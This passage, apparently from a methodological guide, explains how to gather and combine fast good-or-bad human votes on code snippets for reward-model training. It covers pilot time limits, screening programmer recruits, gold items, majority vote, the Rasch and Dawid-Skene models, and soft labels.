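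Good-or-bad voting with a single key press should give cleaner response times than MultiPref did. But these studies all concern choices between two options, and applying them to single snippets means assuming that raters decide faster when a snippet is far above or below their threshold. Long snippets also take longer to read whatever their quality, so a team should compare times only within one rater's votes and among snippets of similar length. A strict time limit also spoils the signal, because slow votes bunch up just before the deadline. The times are worth recording, but the team shouldn't train on them until a pilot shows that they predict careful labels.

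### Finding the limit with a pilot

A team has to measure how many seconds raters need for code, because neither the theory nor the image experiments can supply that number. *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves* (Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein, 2015) did this for other online tasks by varying the time allowed and plotting the error rate against it. The area under the curve was then used to measure how much effort a task needs and to set a fair price. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes a related test that adjusts the display time to find when computer-made images look real.

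A pilot for code could use 100 snippets and 25 raters:

1. Draw the 100 snippets from the same pool as the main project, with a similar mix of lengths and of good and bad code.
2. Have three experienced programmers label them with no time limit, using the same question as the main project. Careful comparisons of code usually take developers minutes, so this is the expensive part. The majority verdict becomes the careful label.
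3. Choose five limits, such as 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds. Divide the snippets into five sets of 20 and the raters into five groups of five.
4. Show every group all five sets, but give each group a different limit for each set. Every snippet then gets five votes at every limit, and no rater sees a snippet twice. This avoids the weakness in Evans and colleagues' design, where people revised their own first answers.
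5. Vary the order of the limits between groups, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same one. Hide the snippet when the time is up, and record an unanswered snippet as a timeout instead of forcing a guess.
6. Plot agreement with the careful labels against the time limit. Draw separate curves for good and bad snippets, and for short and long ones.

Each rater needs about 26 minutes of viewing time, and each point on the main curve is based on up to 500 votes. The team should also check how often the three careful programmers agree with each other. If they agree on only 85% of snippets, no time limit will bring quick raters close to 100% agreement. If the curve is still climbing steeply at 40 seconds, the limits are too short or the snippets are too long.

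### Bits per minute

The curve shows how accurate each limit is, but a team also has to weigh accuracy against the number of votes it can afford. One way is to calculate how much information raters produce per minute. Suppose that half the snippets are good, and that raters are right with probability *a*, which from here on means accuracy and not the bound, whether the snippet is good or bad. A vote then carries

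1 − H(*a*) bits, where H(*a*) is the formula used earlier for lopsided samples, with *a* in place of *p*.

H(*a*) is the uncertainty that remains after the vote. A rater who is always right provides one bit, and one who guesses provides none.

Assume that raters are right 70% of the time after ten seconds. H(0.7) is about 0.88, so each vote carries about 0.12 bits. Six votes a minute give

6 × 0.119 ≈ 0.7 bits per minute.

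Here is the same calculation for a full set of invented pilot results:

| Time per vote | Accuracy | Bits per vote | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 55% | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 5 seconds | 62% | 0.042 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | 70% | 0.119 | 0.71 |
| 20 seconds | 76% | 0.205 | 0.61 |
| 40 seconds | 80% | 0.278 | 0.42 |
| 2 minutes | 90% | 0.531 | 0.27 |

On these figures, ten seconds is the best limit, and the invented team chooses it. Three seconds is too short, because votes that are barely better than guesses give almost no information. The lead over 20 seconds is narrow, and pauses between snippets reduce it. With a two-second pause after each vote, ten seconds gives 0.59 bits per minute and 20 seconds gives 0.56.

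The calculation works only if raters make their mistakes independently. If they do, nine votes at 70% accuracy produce a majority that is right about 90% of the time. That takes 90 seconds of rater time, less than one two-minute vote of the same accuracy. (Even then, the nine votes carry less than nine times 0.119 bits, because they partly repeat each other.)

Now suppose all nine raters are wrong about the same 30% of snippets because those faults take longer than ten seconds to find. The majority is still right only 70% of the time, so the eight extra votes add nothing and the rate falls from 0.7 bits per minute to 0.08. Xing similarly argues that what a model can learn from comparisons depends on how much attention the labels reflect, not on how many there are. An evenly split vote can mean either that two options are close or that the difference is hard to see.

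The team can use the pilot to detect shared mistakes, because every snippet has five votes at each limit. If individual raters are right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority of five should match the careful label on about 84% of snippets. If the majority matches on only 72%, most of the mistakes are shared, and the team should spend its money on longer looks instead of more votes.

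## Recruiting programmers and checking their work

If each rater in the invented project judges 200 snippets, the 9,000 votes require 45 raters. The team has to decide where to find them, check that they can program, and notice if they stop paying attention.

### Where raters come from

*Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 706 people with software experience from six sources: computer science students, developers with apps on Google Play, freelancers on Upwork and Freelancer.com, and workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a similar site. The Google Play developers averaged 11 years of professional experience and the students 2.1. On Freelancer.com, 79% of participants programmed for more than 20 hours a week, compared with 39% on Prolific and 34% of the students.

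More experienced programmers aren't always more skilled in the language a project needs. The students rated their own Python skills highest of any group, and the Google Play developers rated theirs lowest. Self-ratings are also a poor guide to skill. Mechanical Turk workers rated themselves highest in most languages, but Kaur and colleagues warn of fraudulent responses on that platform and advise researchers to screen participants first. They recommend Upwork for practical coding studies.

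Experienced developers are also hard to reach. The researchers emailed 76,978 Google Play developers, offered them entry into a raffle for $50 gift cards, and got 103 valid responses, or about one for every 750 emails.

Volunteers don't need pay, but recruiting them takes work. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, look back at an unpaid survey that attracted 1,048 programmers. One of the three researchers had spent at least an hour a day for three months promoting it on social media. They found little or no sign of fraud in the answers. By contrast, when a team running a medical survey began offering a $5 gift card, it received 2,440 responses in three days and discarded all of them.

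| Source | Cost | Skill | Whose taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Low, since a raffle may be enough | Little professional experience, but often good Python | Beginners, and whoever taught them |
| Paid crowds | A few dollars per session, plus screening | Very mixed | People who do small online tasks for money |
| Freelancers | Professional rates | Mostly regular programmers with a work history to check | People who write code for many clients |
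| Developers from a known company or project | Highest, unless an employer lends their time | High in the languages they use at work | One workplace with its own conventions |
| Volunteers on a public site | No pay, but a lot of promotion | Unknown without a test | People who enjoy judging code |
| Users of a coding tool | Almost nothing per vote once the tool exists | Mixed and rarely measured | The tool's heaviest users |

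Taste varies with experience, so the best raters are people like those who will maintain the code. For a model that writes Python for working programmers, that means choosing freelancers and professional developers over students, even though students would cost less.

### Testing whether a recruit can program

The standard screening questions come from *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2021), by Danilova and colleagues. They tested 16 questions, looking for ones that programmers find quick and other people find hard, and recommended six. Two of the six are about a short piece of pseudocode that reverses a string. One asks for the name of the function's parameter, which 100% of programmers and 13% of non-programmers got right. The other asks what the function returns, which 94% of programmers and 7% of non-programmers got right.

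Many recruits who say they can program fail such tests. Danilova and colleagues found that 42% of the self-declared programmers they recruited through Clickworker, another paid-task site, didn't meet their criteria. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) reports that only 55 of 260 prescreened people correctly answered all six questions and a seventh about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript that the recruits said they used. In *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024), Alami, Zahedi and Ernst asked Prolific users about their work and had them comment on a definition of software quality. They judged about 48% of respondents genuine in each of two studies.

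Suppose 48 of every 100 applicants can program. If the team uses only the question about the returned value, about 45 programmers and 4 others pass, so about 93% of those who pass can program. If the other 52 applicants use an AI system that passes the test 90% of the time, 47 of them pass too, and the share who can program falls to 49%, barely above the 48% with no test.

Danilova's group showed in *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022) that time limits make screening quicker while keeping it reliable, and leave too little time to search Google. Serafini, Otto and colleagues then found in *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers* (2024) that ChatGPT could answer all six recommended questions within those limits. They replaced the text questions with timed pictures of programming concepts. In tests with 121 people,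 their recommended set excluded 99.47% of non-programmers and kept 94.83% of programmers, in under three minutes.

Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* that ChatGPT can now correctly answer static visual screening questions. They recommend six audio questions that reveal the key information step by step under a strict time limit. Non-programmers with ChatGPT struggled with these, while programmers did well, but the study had only 74 participants and the tools keep improving. Some researchers still use the older text questions. For example, the survey in *What Motivates Whom?* (2026) took its screening questions from the 2021 set and required participants to answer all of them correctly.

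Strict screening also turns away real programmers. Ryan and colleagues excluded 86 people from their survey for failing a programming question or an attention check. When they reread those people's full answers, they concluded that up to 74 were genuine developers. Some worked in Python or SQL and may never have seen the C-like pseudocode used in the questions. A team that needs Python raters should therefore test them on Python.

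A video interview is the only method in Ryan and colleagues' comparison that works against human fraud, AI systems and organised survey farms. They call it impractical for surveys, which need hundreds of people for a few minutes each, but a labelling project needs fewer people for longer. Ten-minute calls with 45 raters take seven and a half hours. A recruit who can talk through an unfamiliar Python function on camera can almost certainly program. The invented team recruits freelancers with a work history in Python and video-calls each one.

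Recruits also need some training. Prolific's guide to collecting preference labels, Petrova's *Argilla RLHF dataset guide*, describes a project that accepted people with a perfect approval rate and at least 250 completed studies but didn't train them. Petrova lists training as one of the two main improvements. An approval rate shows that someone completes tasks acceptably, but it isn't evidence that they can read code.

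### Gold items, repeats and response times

Even a good programmer can lose concentration after 150 snippets. To detect this, a team can mix in gold items, snippets whose right answers it already knows. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, call them honeypots. Their raters marked each line of a program correct or wrong, starting with programs whose answers were known. Each right answer raised the estimate of that rater's reliability, and each wrong one lowered it. A team can also use the estimate to weight that rater's votes.

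Gold items for quick votes have to be easy. In the invented pilot, raters are right only 70% of the time after ten seconds, so ordinary snippets would fail many honest people. The team tries out candidate items on its 25 pilot raters and keeps those that at least 23 of them get right in ten seconds. If an honest rater gets 90% of these items right and a guesser gets half, the results depend on the number of items as follows:

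| Gold items | Right answers needed | Honest raters who fail | Guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8% | 19% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 5% |
| 20 | 15 | 1% | 2% |

Twenty gold items among 200 snippets are enough. Half of the gold items should be good and half bad, because a rater who always presses "good" then gets ten right and fails. If 80% of them were good, the same rater would get 16 right and pass. The team should still pay a rater who fails, so that nobody slows down for fear of losing money.

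Gold items cause trouble when the "right" answer is a matter of taste. Suppose the team includes a working function with no comments and marks it bad. A programmer who thinks clear code needs no comments will vote "good" and lose a point. If five of the 20 gold items are like this, that programmer has to get all the other 15 right to pass, and will fail about four times in five. Agreement among the remaining raters goes up and the labels look better, but only because the team has removed the people who disagreed with it about comments.

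The bad gold items should contain a plain mistake, such as a function described as returning the newest record that actually returns the oldest. Good ones are harder to find, since nobody can prove that code is good. The best candidates are functions in several styles that all three careful programmers and nearly every pilot rater approved. A very strict rater might still honestly reject some of these, so the team should check a rater's other votes before dropping that rater.

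Repeated items avoid the problem of taste, because they have no right answer. The rater sees the same snippet twice, far enough apart to have probably forgotten the first vote, and the team checks whether the two votes match. This is a weak test of one person, though. A rater who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are fresh each time, gives matching votes on only

0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of repeats,

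compared with 50% for a guesser and 100% for somebody who always presses "good". Ten repeats can't reliably tell an honest rater from a guesser. But ten from each of 45 raters make 450 pairs, enough to measure the overall noise to within about five percentage points.

Response times are easy to collect. Ryan and colleagues describe a survey that offered a $15 gift card to the first 50 respondents. The researchers received 313 responses that had each taken less than five minutes, suspected that a program had sent them, and were left with only 61 usable responses. In a voting task, the warning signs are a typical time of a second or two on 20-line functions, times that don't increase with the length of the code, and long runs of timeouts. A rater can reject terrible names at a glance, so it is better to compare the rater's median time with the pilot's than to rely on a single fast vote.

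Each rater sees 230 snippets, including 20 gold items and ten repeats as checks. At ten seconds per snippet plus a two-second pause, this takes 46 minutes, including six for the checks.

### Raters who hand the task to an AI system

None of these checks will reliably expose a rater who lets an AI system vote, because the system can probably pass the gold items too. Even if its votes are sensible, the team would be paying human rates for them. And if several raters use the same model, nine votes on a snippet may amount to little more than one opinion.

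The available counts of AI use come from written survey answers, and they are low. Ryan and colleagues cite a survey of programmers in which the researchers removed five of 800 responses as AI-written. Alami and colleagues asked recruits to write a short function and warned them about AI detection. Only two of the 200 entries failed the detector, but about 30% of people dropped out. The researchers suspect that many left because they feared the detector, though the prospect of an interview may also have put people off.

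Both counts could be far too low. Ryan and colleagues had the AI model Claude write a technical answer and then make it "super casual and human-sounding", and ChatGPT judged the result probably human. A rater who only presses a key leaves no wording to examine, so the counts are little help in estimating how many people use AI when voting on code.

Some evidence suggests that short time limits discourage raters from using ChatGPT. Serafini and colleagues told half of their participants to use it on the timed visual questions, but these participants found it unhelpful and changed their approach after a few questions. The researchers also estimated that typing one of the older text questions into ChatGPT, waiting for the reply and choosing an answer took between 23 and 60 seconds. At the same typing speed, a 600-character function would take more than two minutes. Pasting is much faster, but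 the rater still has to wait for a reply and return to the page within ten seconds.

A time limit won't stop software that reads the page and votes by itself. Ryan and colleagues describe an existing tool that can complete whole surveys with humanlike answers. The team could check for such software by having several AI models vote on the same snippets. If a rater agrees with one model on 97% of snippets while other raters agree with it on about 70%, the team can call that rater and ask them to explain a few votes. An honest rater might happen to agree with the model that often, so the match alone isn't proof.

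### Votes gathered during ordinary work

Programmers also judge code while they work, without anyone recruiting them. Copilot Arena is an extension for the code editor VS Code that shows a programmer two completions from different AI models. The programmer picks one to insert into the file, and the extension records the choice as a pairwise preference. Unlike a rater looking at an isolated snippet, the programmer knows what the code is for and can see the rest of the file.

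*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used more than 500 of these choices. The typical completion was 108 characters long, about two or three lines, and came with some 2,200 characters of surrounding code. On 30 examples, the researchers compared the developer's choice with the majority verdict of other people, and the two matched 83% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With so few examples, the true figure could plausibly be from 66 to 93%. The results also suggest that developers give more weight to clarity than AI judges do when choosing a completion, perhaps because developers know their team's conventions.

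Ordinary completion tools collect a simpler signal, because they show one suggestion and the developer either accepts it or keeps typing. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its completion model on such signals. In a simple version of this kind of training, the model might earn 1 point for an accepted suggestion, lose half a point for a rejected one and get nothing for staying silent. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, showing it earns on average

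*p* − 0.5 × (1 − *p*) points,

which is positive only when *p* is above one third. The model therefore learns when to suggest something as well as what to suggest.

Developers may reject a good code suggestion because they wanted something else or already knew what to type, so accepting a suggestion is not equivalent to voting it "good". Mittal and colleagues cite evidence that developers accept only about 25% of automatic completions. Suppose a tool shows 1,000 suggestions, of which 800 are good code. If developers accept 250, they reject at least 550 good ones. Training a reward model to treat every rejection as a "bad" label would then teach it that most of the good code is bad.

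Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality. A developer may accept a flawed suggestion because fixing it is quicker than typing from scratch, or accept one and delete it a minute later. Somebody in a hurry could accept the first `get_users` function because it works, then reject it in review the next day after noticing the security hole. A tool can reduce this problem by recording whether the accepted code is still there a week later, although code may remain only because nobody has looked at it again.

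## Combining many votes into one label

The invented project has nine votes on each snippet, but a reward model needs a single training target for each one. The simplest method is to take the majority vote, which works well when raters are equally reliable, equally strict, and make their mistakes independently.

### What majority vote can and cannot fix

Suppose each rater is independently right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two are:

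0.7³ + (3 × 0.7² × 0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 78%

The same kind of sum gives the results for other numbers of votes:

| Each rater is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) plotted the accuracy of majority-vote labels against the number of voters in *Get Another Label?* and pointed out that each extra vote helps less than the one before. If each voter is right less than 50% of the time, extra votes make the label worse.

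Most raters are right more often than wrong overall, but the majority can still be wrong about a particular snippet. If a tidy function has a security hole that only 40% of raters notice in ten seconds, the majority of nine votes will be correct only 27% of the time.

Raters can average 70% accuracy even when most of them misjudge many of the snippets. Suppose they are right 77.5% of the time on 800 of the invented project's snippets and 40% of the time on the other 200, for an average of 70%. The majority of nine is then right on 97% of the first group but only 27% of the second. Overall it is right on 83%, compared with 90% if raters were 70% accurate on every snippet. About 147 of the 173 wrong labels fall on the 200 hard snippets. More votes per snippet can't raise the total above 84%, and with very many votes it falls towards 80%, because the majority is then almost always wrong about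 the hard snippets.

Real votes show a similar shortfall. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) lists a collection of 560 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with ten votes on each. The average rater was right 84% of the time. If ten votes of that accuracy were independent, their majority would be right about 99% of the time, but the real majority was right on only 89% of the questions.

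Majority vote also gives better raters no extra weight, so it can be less accurate than the best rater alone. If three raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater. If they are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, the majority is again right 79% of the time, which is better than any of the three. Sheng and colleagues derive how small the gap between raters must be for the majority to beat the best one.

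### Strict and lenient raters

A rater who often votes "bad" may be perfectly careful but hard to please. The Rasch model, which test designers have used since the 1960s, can represent this. It normally predicts whether a person will answer a test question correctly, based on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. For votes on code, the snippet's quality *q* replaces ability and the rater threshold *t* replaces difficulty:

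P(rater *j* says "good" to snippet *i*) = sigmoid(*q*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), a function that turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%.

Two raters can disagree about a snippet without either making a mistake, because one is stricter than the other. If a snippet is slightly better than average, with *q* = 0.5, a lenient rater with *t* = −1 calls it good with probability sigmoid(1.5), or 82%. A strict rater with *t* = 1 calls it good with probability sigmoid(−0.5), or 38%.

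The majority can therefore depend on who votes. Suppose two snippets each get five "good" votes out of nine, but the first was rated by lenient raters and the second by strict ones. Majority vote labels both "good", while the Rasch model estimates their qualities as −0.78 and 1.22. A rater with a threshold of 0 would approve the first 31% of the time and the second 77% of the time.

Panels that lopsided are rare, but milder imbalances are not. If 22 of the project's 45 raters were lenient and 23 strict, and the team assigned them at random, about 13% of snippets would get at least seven of their nine votes from the same group.

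Fitting the model means finding the qualities and thresholds that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between *q* and *t* affect the predictions, so the team has to choose a zero point for the scale, for example by setting the average threshold to 0. Raters also need to judge some of the same snippets. Otherwise, a strict rater's votes can look the same as those of a rater who happened to get bad code.

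The model assumes that everyone would rank the snippets in the same order and that raters differ only in how good a snippet must be before they call it "good". This assumption fails when one rater cares mostly about comments and another about speed. The model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, though extended versions relax this.

Wullschleger and colleagues use the Rasch model in its original sense, estimating each rater's ability to give the right answer and each item's difficulty. They warn that the ability estimates could be unfair to raters who hold a valid minority view. Gold items that test taste carry the same risk.

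### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method assumes that every snippet has a true label and estimates how often each rater calls good snippets "good" and how often they call bad snippets "bad". Because nobody knows the true labels, the method starts by guessing them, uses the guesses to estimate the raters' rates, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

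Here is one round in which three raters each voted on the same ten invented snippets. Snippets with the same votes share a row.

| Number of snippets | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | good | good | good | good |
| 3 | bad | bad | good | bad |
| 3 | bad | good | bad | bad |
| 1 | bad | good | good | good |

1. Take the majority verdicts as the first guess. Four snippets are good and six are bad.
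2. Compare each rater's votes with that guess:

| Rater | Says "good" to good snippets | Says "bad" to bad snippets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

3. Use these rates to reconsider every snippet. For the one in the last row of votes, multiply the share of snippets with each label by the chance that the raters would vote as they did:

   if good: 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.10

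   if bad: 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

   The probability that it is good is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 40%.

The majority called this snippet good, but the method now leans towards bad, because B and C also approved half of the bad snippets. The other nine labels don't change. A second round of steps 2 and 3 lowers the probability to 17%, and a third lowers it to 7%. (Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are an accident of the tiny table. In practice, a team would add a small count to each cell so that a few votes can't produce certainty.)

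Under the Rasch model, the same votes may simply mean that rater A is strict, since A approved three snippets while B and C approved seven each. When every rater votes on every snippet, the model ranks snippets by their number of "good" votes, which puts the disputed one between the three that everyone approved and the six that got one "good" vote. The Dawid-Skene method instead gives a probability close to 1 that the disputed snippet is as bad as those six. The votes alone can't show which model is right, but careful labels on a sample of disputed snippets could.

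A more serious weakness is that the method estimates each rater's reliability from agreement among the raters. Suppose seven of nine raters keep missing security holes. The method will label the insecure snippets as good, count the other two raters' correct rejections as errors, and give their votes less weight. It can correct the errors of individual raters, but when most raters share an error, it can be less accurate than majority vote. A later section covers the causes of shared errors.

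Simulations tend to overstate how well the Dawid-Skene method works, because the simulated raters make their mistakes independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote, but only 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when none of the raters were deliberately unhelpful. The lead was 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Hurried raters who overlook faults in code probably err in a similar way. Giving each rater a single reliability weight barely improved on majority vote, because one number can't distinguish a rater who misses positive cases from one who raises false alarms.

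On real votes, the choice of method seems to matter less. Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority vote, the Dawid-Skene method and several versions of their own models on six collections with expert answers. Their models came first on four of the six, but by small margins. The Dawid-Skene method did well on photos of easily confused animals, where it helps to know which species each rater mixes up.

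### Using combined votes directly as a reward

Wong and Tan tried combining raters' votes on code and training models on the result. As coursework, ten students of varying skill marked which lines were wrong in programs written by AI models, each of which had attempted 15 LeetCode problems. The first 19 questions had known answers and were used to make an initial estimate of each student's reliability.

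To combine the votes on a line, Wong and Tan convert each rater's reliability *p* into a weight, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). They add the weights of the raters who marked the line correct, subtract the weights of those who marked it wrong, and turn the total back into a probability with the sigmoid function. Suppose two raters with a reliability of 0.6 call a line correct and one with a reliability of 0.8 calls it wrong:

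0.41 + 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.57, and sigmoid(−0.57) ≈ 36%

The better rater outvotes the other two. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 has no weight, and a vote from a rater below 0.5 counts towards the opposite label.

After the gold items, the method keeps adjusting each rater's reliability according to whether the rater agrees with the combined verdict. As with the Dawid-Skene method, a rater who is right when the others are wrong therefore loses weight. The method also uses only one reliability score per rater, so it can't distinguish raters who miss bugs from raters who see bugs that aren't there.

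The score for a program is the share of its lines with a probability above 50%. Wong and Tan used this score as the reward when they trained the model that wrote the code, so they did not have to train a separate reward model. However, the score exists only for programs that people have labelled.

If a program's score is the fraction of its lines that are correct, a ten-line program still scores 0.9 when one wrong line makes it useless. The same mistake in a 20-line program lowers the score by only half as much, so training could reward padding.

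Wong and Tan trained 17 open models this way and tested them on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They measured how often each model's first attempt passed the tests, and how often at least one of 10 or 100 attempts did.

| Measure | Average gain, HumanEval | Models that improved | Average gain, MBPP | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.2 points | 8 of 17 | 0.2 points | 9 of 17 |
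| Best of 10 | 0.3 points | 12 of 17 | 0.6 points | 10 of 17 |
| Best of 100 | 1.2 points | 10 of 17 | 0.6 points | 10 of 17 |

Only about half of the models improved on their first attempt, and gains of 0.2 points could easily be chance. Wong and Tan regard the gains as significant, and grouped the models by size to argue that they were not random. They didn't test plain majority vote, so the results don't show whether the weighting helped. They acknowledge that the small amount of human feedback may have limited the gains. Both benchmarks only run tests, so the study provides no evidence about readability.

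### When to keep the share of "good" votes

Under majority voting, a snippet with five "good" votes out of nine gets the same label as one with nine. A soft label instead records the share of "good" votes as a probability. If a training program accepts only "good" or "bad", Sheng and colleagues suggest entering the snippet once under each label and weighting each copy by its share of the votes. A snippet with seven "good" votes out of nine would count as seven ninths of a good example and two ninths of a bad one.

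The probability to use as a label depends on what the votes mean. Suppose seven of nine raters say "good". If the label estimates the share of programmers who would approve the snippet, it is 78%. If instead the question has a right answer, good and bad snippets are equally common, and each rater is independently right 70% of the time, the odds that the snippet is good are (0.7 / 0.3)⁵. That is about 69 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. The exponent is five because the two "bad" votes cancel two of the seven "good" ones.

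For a question such as "Is this readable?", the share of yes votes is the better label, because people disagree partly as a matter of taste. For "Does this function return the newest record?", a split vote means somebody made a mistake, so the team should estimate the right answer. The invented project's question, "Is this good code?", mixes the two. A sensible compromise is to use the share of yes votes but override it when a test or an expert has confirmed a bug.

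*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared a model trained on soft labels, which record the share of votes for each answer, with one trained on majority labels. For each of the 2,179 sentence pairs in the training data, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The soft-label model matched the majority verdict on 77.8% of new pairs, compared with 76.9% for the majority-label model, a difference that could be chance. But the soft-label model was much better at recognising which pairs divide people, with a correlation of 0.64 between its uncertainty and human disagreement, compared with 0.49 for the other model.

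Kohli also tried the free substitute of making every label slightly less certain by the same amount. This brought the predictions closer to the human vote shares on average, but it didn't help the model find the disputed pairs.

With fewer votes per pair, the model kept only part of the benefit of having 100:

| Votes per pair | Benefit kept: matching the vote shares | Benefit kept: finding disputed pairs |
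|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A smaller experiment showed the same pattern with safe-or-unsafe judgements of chatbot conversations, which are closer to a binary label for code. With nine votes per snippet, a reward model should therefore be able to learn roughly how popular a snippet is, but not precisely which snippets are controversial.

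Nine votes also give only a rough estimate of the share of programmers who would approve a snippet. If half of all programmers would approve it, the share in a sample of nine will typically be off by about 17 percentage points. Even nine "good" votes out of nine don't prove that everyone would approve. Kohli found that adding a small imaginary count to each answer brought the results from ten votes closer to those from 100. Adding half a vote to both "good" and "bad" turns nine out of nine into 95% and seven out of nine into 75%.

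Soft labels aren't worth the trouble when raters nearly always agree, because the share of good votes is then close to 0 or 1. They also don't combine well with the Dawid-Skene method, which assumes one true label and so treats differences of opinion as errors.

### More votes per snippet or more snippets

Instead of collecting nine votes on each of 1,000 snippets, the hypothetical team could use the same 9,000 votes to label 3,000 snippets with three votes each, or 9,000 with one each. The labels would be less reliable, but the reward model would be trained on far more code.

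Some published results favour labelling more items over collecting more votes per item. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways of using 12,000 labels on each of four language tasks. Labelling 12,000 items once always produced a better model than labelling 4,000 items three times. In detecting offensive statements, for example, the average scores were 81.5 and 80.4. The paper also tested labelling 10,000 items once, training a model, and then collecting two more votes on each of the 1,000 items whose labels fitted the model worst. That scored 81.6, so choosing which items to relabel made up for having fewer items.

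Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found that whether repeated votes produce a better model depends on the raters, the model and the budget. With raters who were right only 55% of the time, repeated votes gave a better model on five of 12 datasets. They helped flexible models most, because these can memorise wrong labels. They also helped more when raters were moderately accurate, because excellent raters don't need checking and a few extra votes from raters barely better than chance don't add much.

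In one simulation with raters who were right 75% of the time, collecting several votes per item worked better until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. Above that, single votes worked better because the model had enough correct examples to learn despite the noise.

These results seem to conflict for a project with 9,000 votes. At that size, repeated votes did better in Lin and colleagues' simulation, while single votes did better in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues' experiments are probably the better guide, because most of their models had already learned from a large amount of text, as a reward model for code would have. Lin and colleagues trained simple models from scratch on artificial data. But Chen and colleagues' labels may have been cleaner than ten-second votes on code, so collecting only one vote per snippet would be risky. Three votes per snippet is a reasonable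 compromise if the only aim is to train a reward model.

Sheng and colleagues add that getting more votes on each item makes more sense when unlabelled items are expensive to prepare. Snippets from a code-writing model cost almost nothing, which is another reason to label more snippets rather than collect more votes on each.

A team can also save votes by stopping early, for example once five of a possible nine raters agree, since the other four can't change the majority. With independent raters who are right 70% of the time, this rule needs an average of 6.9 votes per snippet and gives the same verdicts as collecting all nine, so 9,000 votes would cover about 1,310 snippets instead of 1,000. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) stops collecting votes once the estimated confidence in a label is high enough, and reports simulations in which this allowed about 23% or 50% more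 labelled data for the same money. However, early stopping distorts the vote shares, since a snippet that stops at five to nothing might have ended at five to four.

The team needs to decide separately how many votes to collect on each snippet it sets aside to test the reward model. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to collect one label on each of as many items as possible. As an invented example, if single votes are right 70% of the time, a model that is right on 90% of snippets will match the votes on 66% of them, and one that is right on 80% will match on 62%. The noise narrows the gap, but the better model still scores higher. Both scores are far below the models' actual accuracy, though, so a team that wants to measure that accuracy needs better labels.

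In simulations that scored models against the most common answer, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that one vote or very few per item usually worked best. When the simulations compared a model's answers with the full spread of human votes, more than ten votes per item usually worked best. For at least one of the paper's measures, 1,000 votes in total were enough to compare two models reliably on every dataset.

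If the invented team wanted only a reward model, it could split its 9,000 votes, with three on each of 2,400 training snippets and nine on each of 200 test snippets. It instead collects nine votes on each of 1,000 snippets because it also wants to study its raters. With one vote per snippet, it could not estimate thresholds, run the Dawid-Skene method or measure how often two people agree about the same code.

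## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

When five raters call a snippet good and four call it bad, there are three likely reasons. Some raters may have been careless, for example by misreading a line in the few seconds they had. The raters may have different tastes, in which case each would vote the same way again. Or the snippet may be neither good nor bad, so any of them could easily have voted the other way.

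Giving raters more time with each snippet reduces carelessness but doesn't change their taste, and collecting more votes won't produce the right label for a snippet that doesn't have one. A team can't tell from a five-to-four split which of these problems caused it, so it also needs some raters to judge the same snippet twice.

| Cause | When the same rater votes again | Where the disagreements appear |
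|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The vote often changes, even on clear cases | On all kinds of snippets, mostly from a few raters or late in a session |
| Taste | The vote stays the same | Between the same groups of raters, for example whenever code has many comments |
| Borderline snippet | The vote often changes, whoever the rater is | On particular snippets |

Strict raters also repeat their votes, but their extra "bad" votes fall on every kind of code.

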